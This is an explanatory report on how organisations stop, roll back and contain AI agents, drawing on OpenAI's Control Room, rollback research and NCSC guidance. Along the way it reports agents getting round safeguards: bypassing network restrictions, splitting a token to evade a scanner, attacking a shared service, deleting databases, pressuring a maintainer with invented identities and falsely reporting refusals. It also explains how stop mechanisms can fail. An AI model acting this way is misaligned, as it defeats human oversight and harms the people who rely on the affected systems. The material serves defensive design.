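| End a task | One run | Other runs with the same fault | OpenAI ended a training run in September 2026 |
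| Halt a fleet | Every agent of some kind | Programs the agents have already started | OpenAI then paused all tool use by its most capable models |
| Withdraw a model | All use of one version | Other versions with the same fault | OpenAI replaced the flattering GPT-4o update |

Most alerts are false, and a narrow stop does less harm when they are. Blocking one valid refund delays one customer, while wrongly switching off the large retailer's agent delays 600 refunds an hour. Staff will probably also act sooner if a mistake would do little damage. Someone who can only halt every agent in the company has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

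However, a capable agent may try to work around a narrow stop. One of OpenAI's models split a login token in two to get it past a scanner, and withdrawing the Artifactory login kept other agents out of the rebuilt service only briefly. Once an agent has worked around one restriction, ending its task is safer than adding another.

A wider stop is also right when other agents probably share the fault. In September 2026 a research agent that was not supposed to have access to the live internet found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that it had approved the run on the basis of a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the work is safe. In the safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the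 internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

Ending the run stopped one agent, but the first assumption was now in doubt for other runs too. OpenAI therefore paused all training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and looked for more gaps by attacking the system. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also abandoned training of that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

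OpenAI had taken a similar approach after the break-in at Hugging Face. It first paused its most advanced models in every research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to execute code and reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. Stopping broadly and then restarting whatever proves safe makes sense when nobody yet knows how far a fault extends, as long as the stopped work can wait.

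Stopping all use of a model can also give a company time to build a more selective way to stop it. OpenAI paused all access to a long-running model when it began to fail in ways the company's tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built the monitor that can pause a single session.

### How Control Room works

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping AI models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering every research workload that draws output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explain the procedure:

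1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves a model acting as an agent, the researcher must also link it to an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model and generates the output.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
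4. If it does, the engine generates the output.
5. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated and the engine refuses the request, along with every later one.
6. If the engine can't get an answer because Control Room itself is down, it also refuses.

A job may use several models at once, and one stop order cuts off all of them.

The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching. The engines handle so many requests that checking each one with the central service would be a heavy load, so they can reuse a recent answer for a short time. If Control Room confirmed a job's permission just before someone ordered a stop, the engines may keep using that answer until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

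Requests for model output pass through a small number of fairly uniform programs, so OpenAI can install the check there once and apply it to everyone. The check can then cut off a job's output even if the job's own code has bugs. If the check were in the researchers' code instead, a faulty job would be responsible for stopping itself. Many teams also write that code and change it often, and any of them could introduce a bug that disables the check.

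This works only if every engine contains the check. According to CIOL, OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorised engines that might bypass it. The company has not published an independent security assessment showing that no unauthorised engine can bypass the check.

If the engines refuse every request while Control Room is down, an attacker or an agent cannot escape control by disabling it. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI's statement that all requests will fail until the service resumes, even if someone disabled it on purpose. However, a fault in Control Room stops good research along with bad. If the service were available 99.9% of the time, outages would halt research for almost nine hours a year, which a laboratory could easily tolerate.

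Control Room covers research, not the public ChatGPT service, which runs on more centralised systems that already have ways to take a model offline. OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were mistakes, so outsiders can judge its design but not how well it performs.

### Where the time goes

OpenAI's August rules allow 30 minutes to notify staff of a serious concern and another 30 to decide whether to pause. Adding the 35-second halt from Control Room brings the total to 60 minutes and 35 seconds, so the halt takes about 1% of the time.

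The retailer losing $400 a minute would lose $24,000 over the hour, including about $230 during the 35-second halt. Eliminating the halt would shorten the whole path by 1%, while halving the time allowed for the decision would shorten it by 25%. These times are upper limits rather than averages. If staff responded in five minutes, the halt would be a larger share of the total, but still a small one.

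The September incident followed the same pattern. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later. The run then continued for roughly two and a half hours until someone ended it by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped at all.

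Those two and a half hours are five times what the August rule allows for the most serious alerts. If this alert was in that class, staff missed the limit within five weeks of its publication. If it wasn't, the class was too narrow, because it excluded a model that had reached the internet. A faster off switch would not have helped in either case.

Monitors can now automatically send a stop order to Control Room when an alert is severe enough. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring that come before any human response, the last of which is an automated investigation. If one of these layers orders the stop, there is no half-hour wait for a human decision, and the 35 seconds start to matter. If all of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running at once, they would have had nearly seven hours of combined working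 time in 35 seconds.

### How a stop can fail

Cutting off a model's output does not end work the model has already started. A job's program may keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, which is harmless if the program is only waiting for the model's next answer. But suppose an agent has written a script that emails 10,000 customers. The script runs without the model, so it will send every message unless someone ends it or revokes its access to the email account. Payments and orders already sent to other companies are even harder to stop, and people usually have to offset them afterwards.

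Copies of the agent may be running elsewhere under other identifiers, and a stop order for one job does not affect them. This is useful when only one job is faulty, but dangerous when all of them are. For example, the agents still running after the apparently accidental interruption on 12 July continued the attack.

Control Room governs only output from OpenAI's own engines, but the agent in the September incident was getting answers from another organisation's chatbot. A program that the agent left behind could in principle have kept querying the chatbot for instructions. OpenAI has since blocked that route at two independent points, either of which would have been enough. A company that wants to be sure it can stop an agent therefore has to control the agent's network access as well as the model.

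Many companies use software that restarts any program that crashes, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and undo it. Under Control Room, a restarted job would still get no output if it kept its old identifier, but if it registered again, it might receive a new identifier and continue. Whoever orders the stop should therefore also disable the automatic restart.

Sometimes the switch works but nobody on duty has the authority to use it. A small shop that rents its agent may have to telephone the supplier, whose office may be closed. In a large company, the engineer who sees the fault may need permission from a manager who is asleep. A company can easily fix this by naming one person on each shift who may order a stop without asking permission, and promising not to punish that person for a reasonable false stop. It should also decide beforehand who may approve a restart, since OpenAI's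 restart on 7 July let its agents back into the service they had just taken over.

### Stopping in the middle of a job

Some systems are dangerous when they stop halfway, so factory engineers let certain machines brake before cutting the power. AI agents that handle money can have the same problem.

Suppose a trading agent buys $5 million of shares and is about to offset most of the risk with a second trade that would gain value if the market fell. If its owner halts it before the second trade, the firm is left with $5 million of unprotected shares, and a 2% fall in the market costs the firm $100,000. It would be safer to permit only trades that reduce the firm's risk, and cut the agent off when the position is closed.

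Wang and colleagues built this kind of graduated response into MI9, their software for supervising agents. It can restrict an agent in stages, so the owner doesn't have to choose between letting it run fully and stopping it.

A graduated stop works only if the agent can still do the remaining work properly. Knight Capital's faulty program could not have closed its own positions, because its fault was sending unwanted orders. At Knight's rate of loss, five minutes of winding down would have cost about $50 million. When a fault affects the actions needed to finish safely, a person or a separate, simpler program should take over and close the position. A graduated stop also needs a deadline, after which the owner cuts the agent off even if the work is unfinished.

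Other people may depend on the agent too. In November 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned that stopping AI systems can cause collateral disruption. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort test results by urgency. If the agent stops overnight, an urgent result may sit unread among hundreds of routine ones. The hospital could prepare a simple rule that sends every abnormal result to a doctor whenever the agent is off. This would create extra work, but it would let the hospital leave the agent off safely.

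Control Room refuses all requests during a failure. This suits a research laboratory, where a paused experiment can usually resume the next day, but it would be a bad design for that hospital unless the simple rule were already in place. Anyone who copies the design should first find out what happens when every request is refused.

### How much downtime is affordable

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that AI laboratories can tolerate a lot of downtime. Training is easy to interrupt because engineers regularly save the model's state. If they save it every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour of progress, plus the time the computers are idle.

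OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is good evidence for the argument. Besides the September pause, it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In mid-August its largest planned training run and a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its more capable model, were still on hold. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure systems.

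OpenAI survived all this, but it said the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and did not put a price on the downtime. Its pauses were also partial, since other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This shows that a leading laboratory can stop some of its most important work for weeks after a serious incident. It is less certain that one would do so after a weak alert while competitors were still training.

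Small interruptions are far easier to tolerate. In the earlier example of a company with 100,000 runs a day, 59 alerts remained after the follow-up check. If the company paused each of those runs for half an hour for review, it would lose about 30 hours of running time a day. If an average run lasts an hour, that is 0.03% of the total. A company that accepts even 1% downtime could pause automatically on every one of these alerts, and a shortage of reviewers would limit it long before downtime did.

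This reasoning applies less well to a company whose customers depend on its agents. A laboratory that pauses for an hour loses an hour of research, but an online shop could lose an hour of sales and some customers who don't come back. Such a company can still use narrow pauses and schedule its drills for quiet hours.

### Shutdown drills

A shutdown drill is a rehearsal in which staff stop a working system on purpose. Drills take little time compared with the pauses that OpenAI has already accepted. A one-hour drill every month would take 12 hours a year, so a two-week pause lasts as long as 28 years of drills.

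Homeland Security News Wire's article for defence buyers proposes a stand-down test, in which an organisation must prove that its agents will stop when ordered to. Buyers could make passing the test a condition of purchase. This is a sensible place to start because buyers have the most influence before they sign the contract, and a supplier that can't stop its agents in a demonstration is unlikely to stop them in an emergency.

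A useful test would interrupt agents in the middle of real tasks, without warning the staff on duty, because stopping an idle agent proves very little. It would include an agent that has started a script and another that a helper program restarts. The tester should measure the time from the stop order to the last action anywhere, including actions by scripts, rather than to the model's last output. Afterwards, the tester should check for copies still running and jobs left half done. For systems such as the hospital's, the first drills should use a test copy of the system.

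A drill should also include the decision to stop. If the tester tells an engineer to press the button, the drill measures only the 1% of the path that OpenAI has already made fast. Planting a fault and waiting to see what people do would measure the whole path. OpenAI learned from a real incident that its automatic stop didn't fire and that staff were unsure what to do next. It would probably have discovered both problems in a drill if it had planted a forbidden internet connection in a training run in early September.

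A passed drill shows that particular people could stop particular agents on that day, with those tools, within the measured time. That is worth knowing, and many companies probably couldn't show even this. But a passed drill doesn't show that the same people would notice a fault nobody had planted, and one success is weak evidence of reliability. Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

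Companies need to repeat shutdown drills when the system changes, just as they need to repeat tests of a detector. A new tool may let an agent start programs that the old shutdown method doesn't reach, and a new employee may not know who can order a shutdown.

Passing a drill is also weak evidence that a model wouldn't interfere with a real shutdown, since a model that would interfere might recognise the drill and cooperate. This is unlikely with the refund agent. The company is more likely to discover that an agent is missing from its list. A drill tests only the agents on that list, so the company should check the list against its payment records and network logs before the drill starts.

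## Undoing what a system has done

The owner of the refund shop can restore the old policy in about a minute, but that won't recover any of the lost £12,000. People use "rollback" to mean both returning a model or its settings to an earlier version and repairing what the system has changed in the world. Restoring a version is quick because the company controls the computers involved, but repairing the damage can take weeks because somebody has to find every change the agent made and often needs another company's agreement to reverse it.

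*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state in the same way. A program can always cut the agent's context, the text it is working from, back to an earlier point, because the context is only data. The agent's effects on the world are only partly reversible.

Restoring only an agent's context can cause new damage. Suppose a program returns an agent to a point just before it paid a supplier. The agent finds no payment in its context and pays again. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's working environment along with its context, and keeps information from the failed attempt. Restoring both still can't recall a payment that has reached the supplier's bank, so the agent also needs a lasting record of what it has done outside that environment.

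### Returning to an earlier version

A company can switch back quickly only if it has an older version ready to run. AI Engineer's *Agents Need Feature Flags* (2026), based on a talk by the engineer Sachin Gupta, recommends a setting that selects which model handles each request, so staff can switch to a prepared fallback without installing new code. Gupta suggests aiming to withdraw a faulty prompt within 30 minutes. OpenAI took about a day to restore the older GPT-4o.

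A staged release leaves fewer users to move back if the new version fails. Gupta would give a new prompt to 5% of test users and go no further if its error rate is more than 2% above the old one's. Gupta doesn't specify in the talk whether this means 2% of the old rate or 2 percentage points. If the old rate is 10%, the limit would be 10.2% in the first case and 12% in the second, and reliably detecting the smaller difference takes about 100 times as many runs.

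Besides the model, Gupta lists the agent's instructions, tools, stored memory, freedom to act without approval and sub-agents (further agents that it starts) as things that may need to be restored to an earlier version. If the refund agent had saved a note that whole-order refunds were now normal, it might keep following the note after the owner restored the old policy. Conversations already under way can also continue under the new policy if the software reads its settings only when a conversation starts. A company should therefore save all these settings as a set and test that they still work together.

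Withdrawing a model disrupts the people who depend on it. A business that has built its agent on only one model has an outage if the supplier withdraws it. Even if the business has a fallback, the replacement may behave slightly differently, and Gupta warns that such differences can take days to notice. A supplier can reasonably give notice before withdrawing a model with a minor fault, but probably not before withdrawing one that is urging people to act impulsively.

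### Restoring data

A snapshot is a complete copy of the data at one moment, and a transaction log is a list of every change in order. Suppose a system takes a snapshot at midnight, an agent corrupts 30 customer records at 10 a.m., and staff enter 200 new orders by noon. Restoring the snapshot would repair the 30 records but erase the 200 orders. With a log that records the old values and who made each change, staff could reverse the agent's 30 changes and keep the orders.

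In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files that somebody else had since changed. Restoring the saved file erased the later work in all eight cases. A program that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the changes were in separate paragraphs. Where the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the program left the file for a person to sort out. In a similar database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that had been added since. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check against that state would have passed.

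Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed version. A leaked medical record does not meet the last condition, however good the backup is.

### A trip that fails halfway

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may offset the change, as a refund offsets a wrong charge. The standard method comes from database research. Long transactions can tie up a database and delay shorter ones, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. If any step fails, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part that was completed.

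*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes sagas as running their compensations in reverse order. If a saga has steps T1, T2 and T3, and T3 fails, the system runs C2 to offset T2 and then C1 to offset T1.

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent arranges a trip for a client who uses a wheelchair. It completes five steps, then finds that no accessible hire car is available.

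| Completed step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open a trip file | Delete the file | Nothing |
| 2. Book a £300 flight | Cancel it | The airline keeps £60 |
| 3. Book a £400 hotel room | Cancel it before the deadline | Nothing |
| 4. Charge the client's card £750 | Refund £750 | A £10 card fee, and a few days' wait for the client |
| 5. Email the client that the trip is confirmed | Send a correction | The client has read the email and may have acted on it |

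The agency can fully reverse the trip file and the hotel booking, but it can only offset the flight and the card charge, at a cost of £70. It can't undo the email. If the client has already bought a £90 concert ticket for that evening, a correction won't get the money back.

Reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The trip file holds the booking numbers, so an agent that deleted it first might not be able to cancel the flight or the hotel. But Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* points out that exact reverse order isn't always best. If the hotel's free cancellation ends in ten minutes, the agent should cancel the room first.

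Compensating actions can also go wrong. If the refund request times out and the agent repeats it, the client may receive £1,500. Microsoft therefore recommends making each step safe to repeat, for example by refunding a booking only if nobody has refunded it yet. It also treats compensation as a last resort. Another hire firm may have a suitable car, so the client should decide whether to keep looking or cancel.

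Doing the steps in a better order would have avoided most of this. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the point of no return the "pivot". Steps before the pivot should have compensating actions, and the system should be able to repeat steps after it until they succeed. If the agent had looked for the car first and sent the email last, the same failure would have done the agency no harm.

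### Whether agents can do this reliably

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a similar problem. Each agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the other two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, and so did one with extra instructions on how to recover. *SagaLLM* (2025), which plans a workflow together with its compensating actions, succeeded once.

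The team's own system, RAC, succeeded twice. It logs every tool call. When a call fails, RAC retries it or looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it goes back through the log and reverses each call with a matching undo tool. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all four systems failed every attempt. Three attempts each are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it. But the results are a good reason to test an agent's recovery before relying on it.

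Undo has worked better inside a single company's systems. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and the system uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each attempted repair. STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier repair agents. Reversible actions can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, because it can try a repair and undo it if necessary.

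Undoing less can also save work. Zhai and colleagues studied users who changed their minds partway through a task. Their method goes back only to the earliest action that conflicts with the new request. It discarded 0.8 completed actions per run, compared with 11.4 for starting again, and the results were about equally good. The tools were simulated, so the study did not test the difficulty of cancelling something with a real company, such as an airline.

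This remains a small field. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined, which supports the premise that research could close part of the gap.

### Sorting actions beforehand

The agency needed to decide how to treat the confirmation email before the agent sent it. Zhai and colleagues argue more generally that better planning can't remove the harm from an action the agent has already taken. Companies can reduce that harm by adding cancellation functions to their tools and leaving irreversible steps until last.

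Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy. They applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can use.

| Class | Example from the trip | Policy | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up flights | Act alone | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Open a trip file | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| Compensable | Book a flight | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 3.4% |
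| Hard to recover | Change who can log in to the client's account | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | Email the client | Never act alone | 21.5% |

Among the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible. These labels are drafts written with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Reversibility is evidently hard to judge from a tool's description, and the draft labels may overstate it.

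Waghmare and Sufi applied one version of their policy to 1,209 recorded runs with no attack in them, and it would have paused the agent for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. People who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests. An agreed budget would reduce the number of requests for compensable actions. The travel agency could, for instance, let its agent risk up to £100 in cancellation fees per trip without asking.

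Blocking an action can interfere more with a system's work. Kang and colleagues' system looks for a way to undo each proposed action, scores every undo step from 0 to 1, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.8. A cancellation that loses 10% of the value might score 0.9 and pass, while an email to an outsider would score 0. On airline tasks, four of six models did better with the system, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all 18 combinations of model and task type, only eight improved, and one model's score fell by 0.24 points on retail tasks. These task scores measure completed work rather than prevented harm, so they don't show whether blocking prevents enough harm to justify any lost work.

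Delaying an action is often cheaper than either. If the agency's software had held every email for 20 minutes, it could have discarded the confirmation when the car search failed. The delay needs to be longer than the time it takes to detect a fault and decide what to do. The large retailer with good controls, which takes 15 minutes to notice a fault and five to decide, would need to hold its refunds for a little over 20 minutes.

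Software should do the sorting, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, and Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The software also needs a safe default for tools it doesn't recognise. Waghmare and Sufi treat such tools as irreversible. RAC instead treats a tool with no known undo as having no side effects, so it could skip a deletion during recovery and still report success.

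Backups need separate credentials, or they can be lost along with the live data, as happened at PocketOS. An agent may need permission to save new copies, but it should not have any login that can delete or overwrite old ones. The same applies to the transaction log, since staff can't reverse changes that the agent has removed from the record.

### AIR: agents that repair their own damage

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents a system that guides an agent through detecting, containing, recovering from and preventing incidents. A person writes rules in ordinary language. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, what counts as an incident and how to respond.

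In one example, an agent preparing a report copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. After the tool call, a rule prompts the agent to inspect the folder. The agent finds the copy, deletes it, checks for others and ends the task. AIR then has the agent write a new rule that blocks future plans to copy system files into such folders.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on 750 risky coding tasks, 250 tasks in a simulated home and 210 browser tasks, all with GPT-5. The agents often refused or failed, so the 1,210 tasks produced only 757 incidents. AIR detected 542 of 567 incidents in the coding tasks, all 143 in the home and 44 of 47 in the browser. It repaired 134 of the incidents in the home and 43 in the browser. When the agents had to work out a remedy without written instructions, the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% in the home and from 98% to 77% in the browser.

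The coding results provide much less evidence about recovery. Xiao and colleagues scored it in only seven of the 25 risk categories, where AIR repaired all 122 incidents. They marked the other 18 categories, with 445 incidents, as irreversible, including deleting files and posting them online. A backup could have made some of the deletions reversible, but AIR relies on the tools the agent already has.

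AIR also seemed to prevent incidents, which fell from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds of the same 100 coding tasks. This shows that AIR can stop known failures from recurring, but repeating the same tasks doesn't test whether it would prevent new ones. The researchers wrote the main rules from the benchmarks' own lists of risks and judged the outcomes by hand, so the detection rates are probably higher than a company would get with failures it hadn't foreseen.

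AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, though its checks made them take 40% to 44% longer. In the incidents, AIR took about 7 to 12 seconds to detect a problem and another 11 to 26 seconds to repair it. That is fast enough to remove an exposed file before many people find it, but the check begins only after the tool call has finished. The agent that caused the damage must also repair it, which is reasonable when it misunderstood an instruction but risky when its judgement is at fault.

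## Limiting what a failure can reach

The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and a person may need longer than that just to read an alert. When harm happens that quickly, most of the protection has to come from limits set before the fault began.

In the loss formula, containment lowers the rate of harm and can also reduce the harm done at once. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in an NCSC statement that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough".

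### What each limit does

Narrow permissions restrict which systems an agent can touch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives a hypothetical example. A company lets an agent that installs software updates write almost anywhere on its devices. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent could write only to the folders that updates go in, it could not have deleted the logs, however it interpreted the request.

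Short-lived credentials limit how long a lost or stolen login is dangerous. If a token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for an hour at most. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have been useless if it had already expired. Expiry does much less to limit an agent that is allowed to renew its token. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an approval can then stay in force after it should have ended.

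Giving each agent a separate identity lets operators stop one without stopping the others, though it doesn't prevent damage directly. If 50 agents share a login, withdrawing it cuts off all 50, and operators can't tell from the logs which one caused the trouble. The agencies recommend keeping a register of agents, refusing access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. That comparison should also find forgotten agents that a shutdown drill would miss.

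Isolated execution means running an agent in a sandbox or on a machine of its own. One of OpenAI's models issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to end. On an isolated machine, such a command could destroy only the agent's own work.

Blocking network access by default and allowing only the connections a task needs keeps a fault from reaching other organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in its hacking tests. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The agent used access it already had, so the sandbox had not failed.

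Spending and rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in an hour or a day. They are easy to set because the owner can choose a maximum bill without predicting what will go wrong. The agencies describe a group of agents that keep handing unclear tasks to each other and making more tool calls until the system is overloaded. A cap on calls would end this even if nobody understood the cause. But the cap has to block any calls above it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not block orders because it was not connected to the firm's order flow.

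Separating agents keeps one failure from becoming several. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool used by a customer support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Separate permissions and a check on every request between agents would make that move much harder. The agents' failures in July were not independent, and these measures would also make such failures more independent.

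### Forty databases or one

Suppose a company has 40 databases, each with 50,000 customer records, and correcting a damaged record costs £2 in staff time. An agent goes wrong at midnight, and nobody notices until 6 a.m.

If the agent can write to all 40 databases without a cap, it can delete each one with a single command. At nine seconds per deletion, it would finish in six minutes. The largest possible loss is 2 million records, or £4 million. Noticing the deletions at 1 a.m. instead of 6 a.m. would not reduce that loss.

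Suppose an agent can write to only one database and change at most 100 records an hour. If it starts damaging records at midnight, it can damage 600 by 6 a.m., at a cost of £1,200. Noticing and stopping it at 1 a.m. would save £1,000 of that, so the cap makes the failure slow enough for a monitor to be useful.

How much a cap limits the damage depends on what it counts. Many databases let one command change thousands of records, so a cap of 100 commands an hour would allow the agent to delete everything it can reach.

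| What the agent may change | Largest loss if the cap counts records | Largest loss if the cap counts commands |
|---|---|---|
| 40 databases, no cap | £4,000,000 | £4,000,000 |
| One database, no cap | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 40 databases, 100 changes an hour | £1,200 | £4,000,000 |
| One database, 100 changes an hour | £1,200 | £100,000 |

Restricting the agent to one database limits the damage if the cap fails, though it doesn't lower the figure any further if the cap works. It can also keep the agent out of databases such as payroll, where 600 wrong entries might cost far more than £2 each. The database or another program outside the agent should enforce both limits, because an agent may miscount its own changes.

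Neither limit prevents a leak, because an agent can copy all 50,000 records without changing any of them. The company also needs to limit how many records the agent can read and where it can send them.

### The NCSC's advice

On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, which formal guidance will eventually replace. Turner describes the advice in detail in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC advises organisations to decide first how much autonomy the job needs and how much risk they will accept, and then to write down what the agent must never do. They should put those rules in the agent's instructions but not rely on them, since the agent may interpret them in unexpected ways or lose track of them during a long task. They also shouldn't rely on the model's built-in safeguards.

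The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox and grades the restrictions on a four-level scale. For networks, the scale runs from unrestricted access to no outside connection at all, with the model running locally. A similar scale for computing runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware. Few businesses could do everyday work with no outside connection. The shop's refund agent, for example, has to reach a payment service, so its owner would have to settle for a short list of permitted connections.

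Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. The NCSC counts every credential an agent can use as part of its "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could affect. It suggests placing a separate program between the agent and the service to add the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it. This would stop an agent from leaking a password or passing it to another agent, although the agent could still misuse the service through that program. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, separate the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the system that runs the model. Otherwise, an agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to reach the controls.

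The NCSC also suggests that organisations first run experiments in office hours, and let agents work at night or at weekends only once the controls have proved effective. This would have helped with the refund agent, whose worst hours were when nobody was on shift. It also advises organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent they are dealing with, for instance by using internet addresses traceable to the owner. Hugging Face might then have been able to call OpenAI on the day it locked out the July attackers.

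The NCSC also says that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. This may require restricting the agent's network access and cutting its link to its model, as well as ending its own process. Cutting network access would stop a script the agent left running from sending emails or payments, but the script could still damage files on its own machine. Tests of an emergency stop should therefore check all three measures.

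The May guidance is more restrictive, limiting agents to low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material and ruling out broad or unrestricted access. The NCSC helped to write it, yet its own August advice covers agents with a lot of autonomy, presumably because organisations are deploying them anyway. The May guidance also recommends extending an agent's access in stages and automatically narrowing its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which combines detection with containment.

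### How a shared service undoes isolation

OpenAI made similar changes to its research systems after July 2026. It ran its agents on isolated machines behind two independent layers of network control and hardened the services that many of them share.

The two layers protect best when they fail independently. Suppose each layer has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap that an agent could use. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that both layers have one is 1 in 10,000. If both gaps would come from an error in the same settings file, the chance is still 1 in 100. OpenAI's changes had evidently not closed every gap by September, when a research agent got through the network restrictions.

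Shared services matter because two agents that can both write to and read from the same service can communicate through it, however well their machines are separated. The agents in July were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they could all use the same software package service. About 1,200 agents used the main message board. Connecting every pair of them directly would have taken about 720,000 links, but a single shared service had the same effect.

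A company that wants to check its isolation should therefore list what its agents share, which might include a calendar, a ticket system, a folder of documents and the logs, as well as what separates them. Preventing isolated agents from writing to logs, as the May guidance advises, protects the evidence investigators need and removes one thing the agents could share. Giving each agent its own copy of a service would be safer still, but someone has to pay for the copies and keep them up to date.

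### Garman's case against relying on the emergency brake

On 23 November 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), published an essay arguing that better engineering is a more reliable way to make AI safe than a kill switch. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* quotes his comparison with a car, in which brakes, steering and suspension work together to keep the driver safe and "the emergency brake is there as a last resort". Garman wants engineers to control what a system can do whichever model it runs, stress-test those controls and monitor the model continuously. He argues that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

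Restricting what an agent can reach is clearly the right priority for sudden failures like the one at PocketOS. But some harm happens entirely within an agent's permissions. GPT-4o did harm through its conversations with people, which OpenAI had to allow. No restriction on databases or networks would have prevented that, so OpenAI needed to notice the problem and withdraw the model. An emergency stop can therefore be worth a good deal of research even if it is the last line of defence.

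Garman's upper limit on permissions is also high. If the operator administers all 40 databases, an agent with the same permissions could still cause the £4 million loss. Most of the protection comes from giving the agent "far fewer" permissions than the operator has.

Amazon has a commercial interest in the argument. Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) puts AWS's third-quarter cloud sales at $46 billion. At its annual conference the week after the essay, AWS launched controls for agents, including one that gives every agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Moore (2026), in *Get the foundation right*, notes that Garman also called on companies to be bold in deploying AI. The agencies, by contrast, advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

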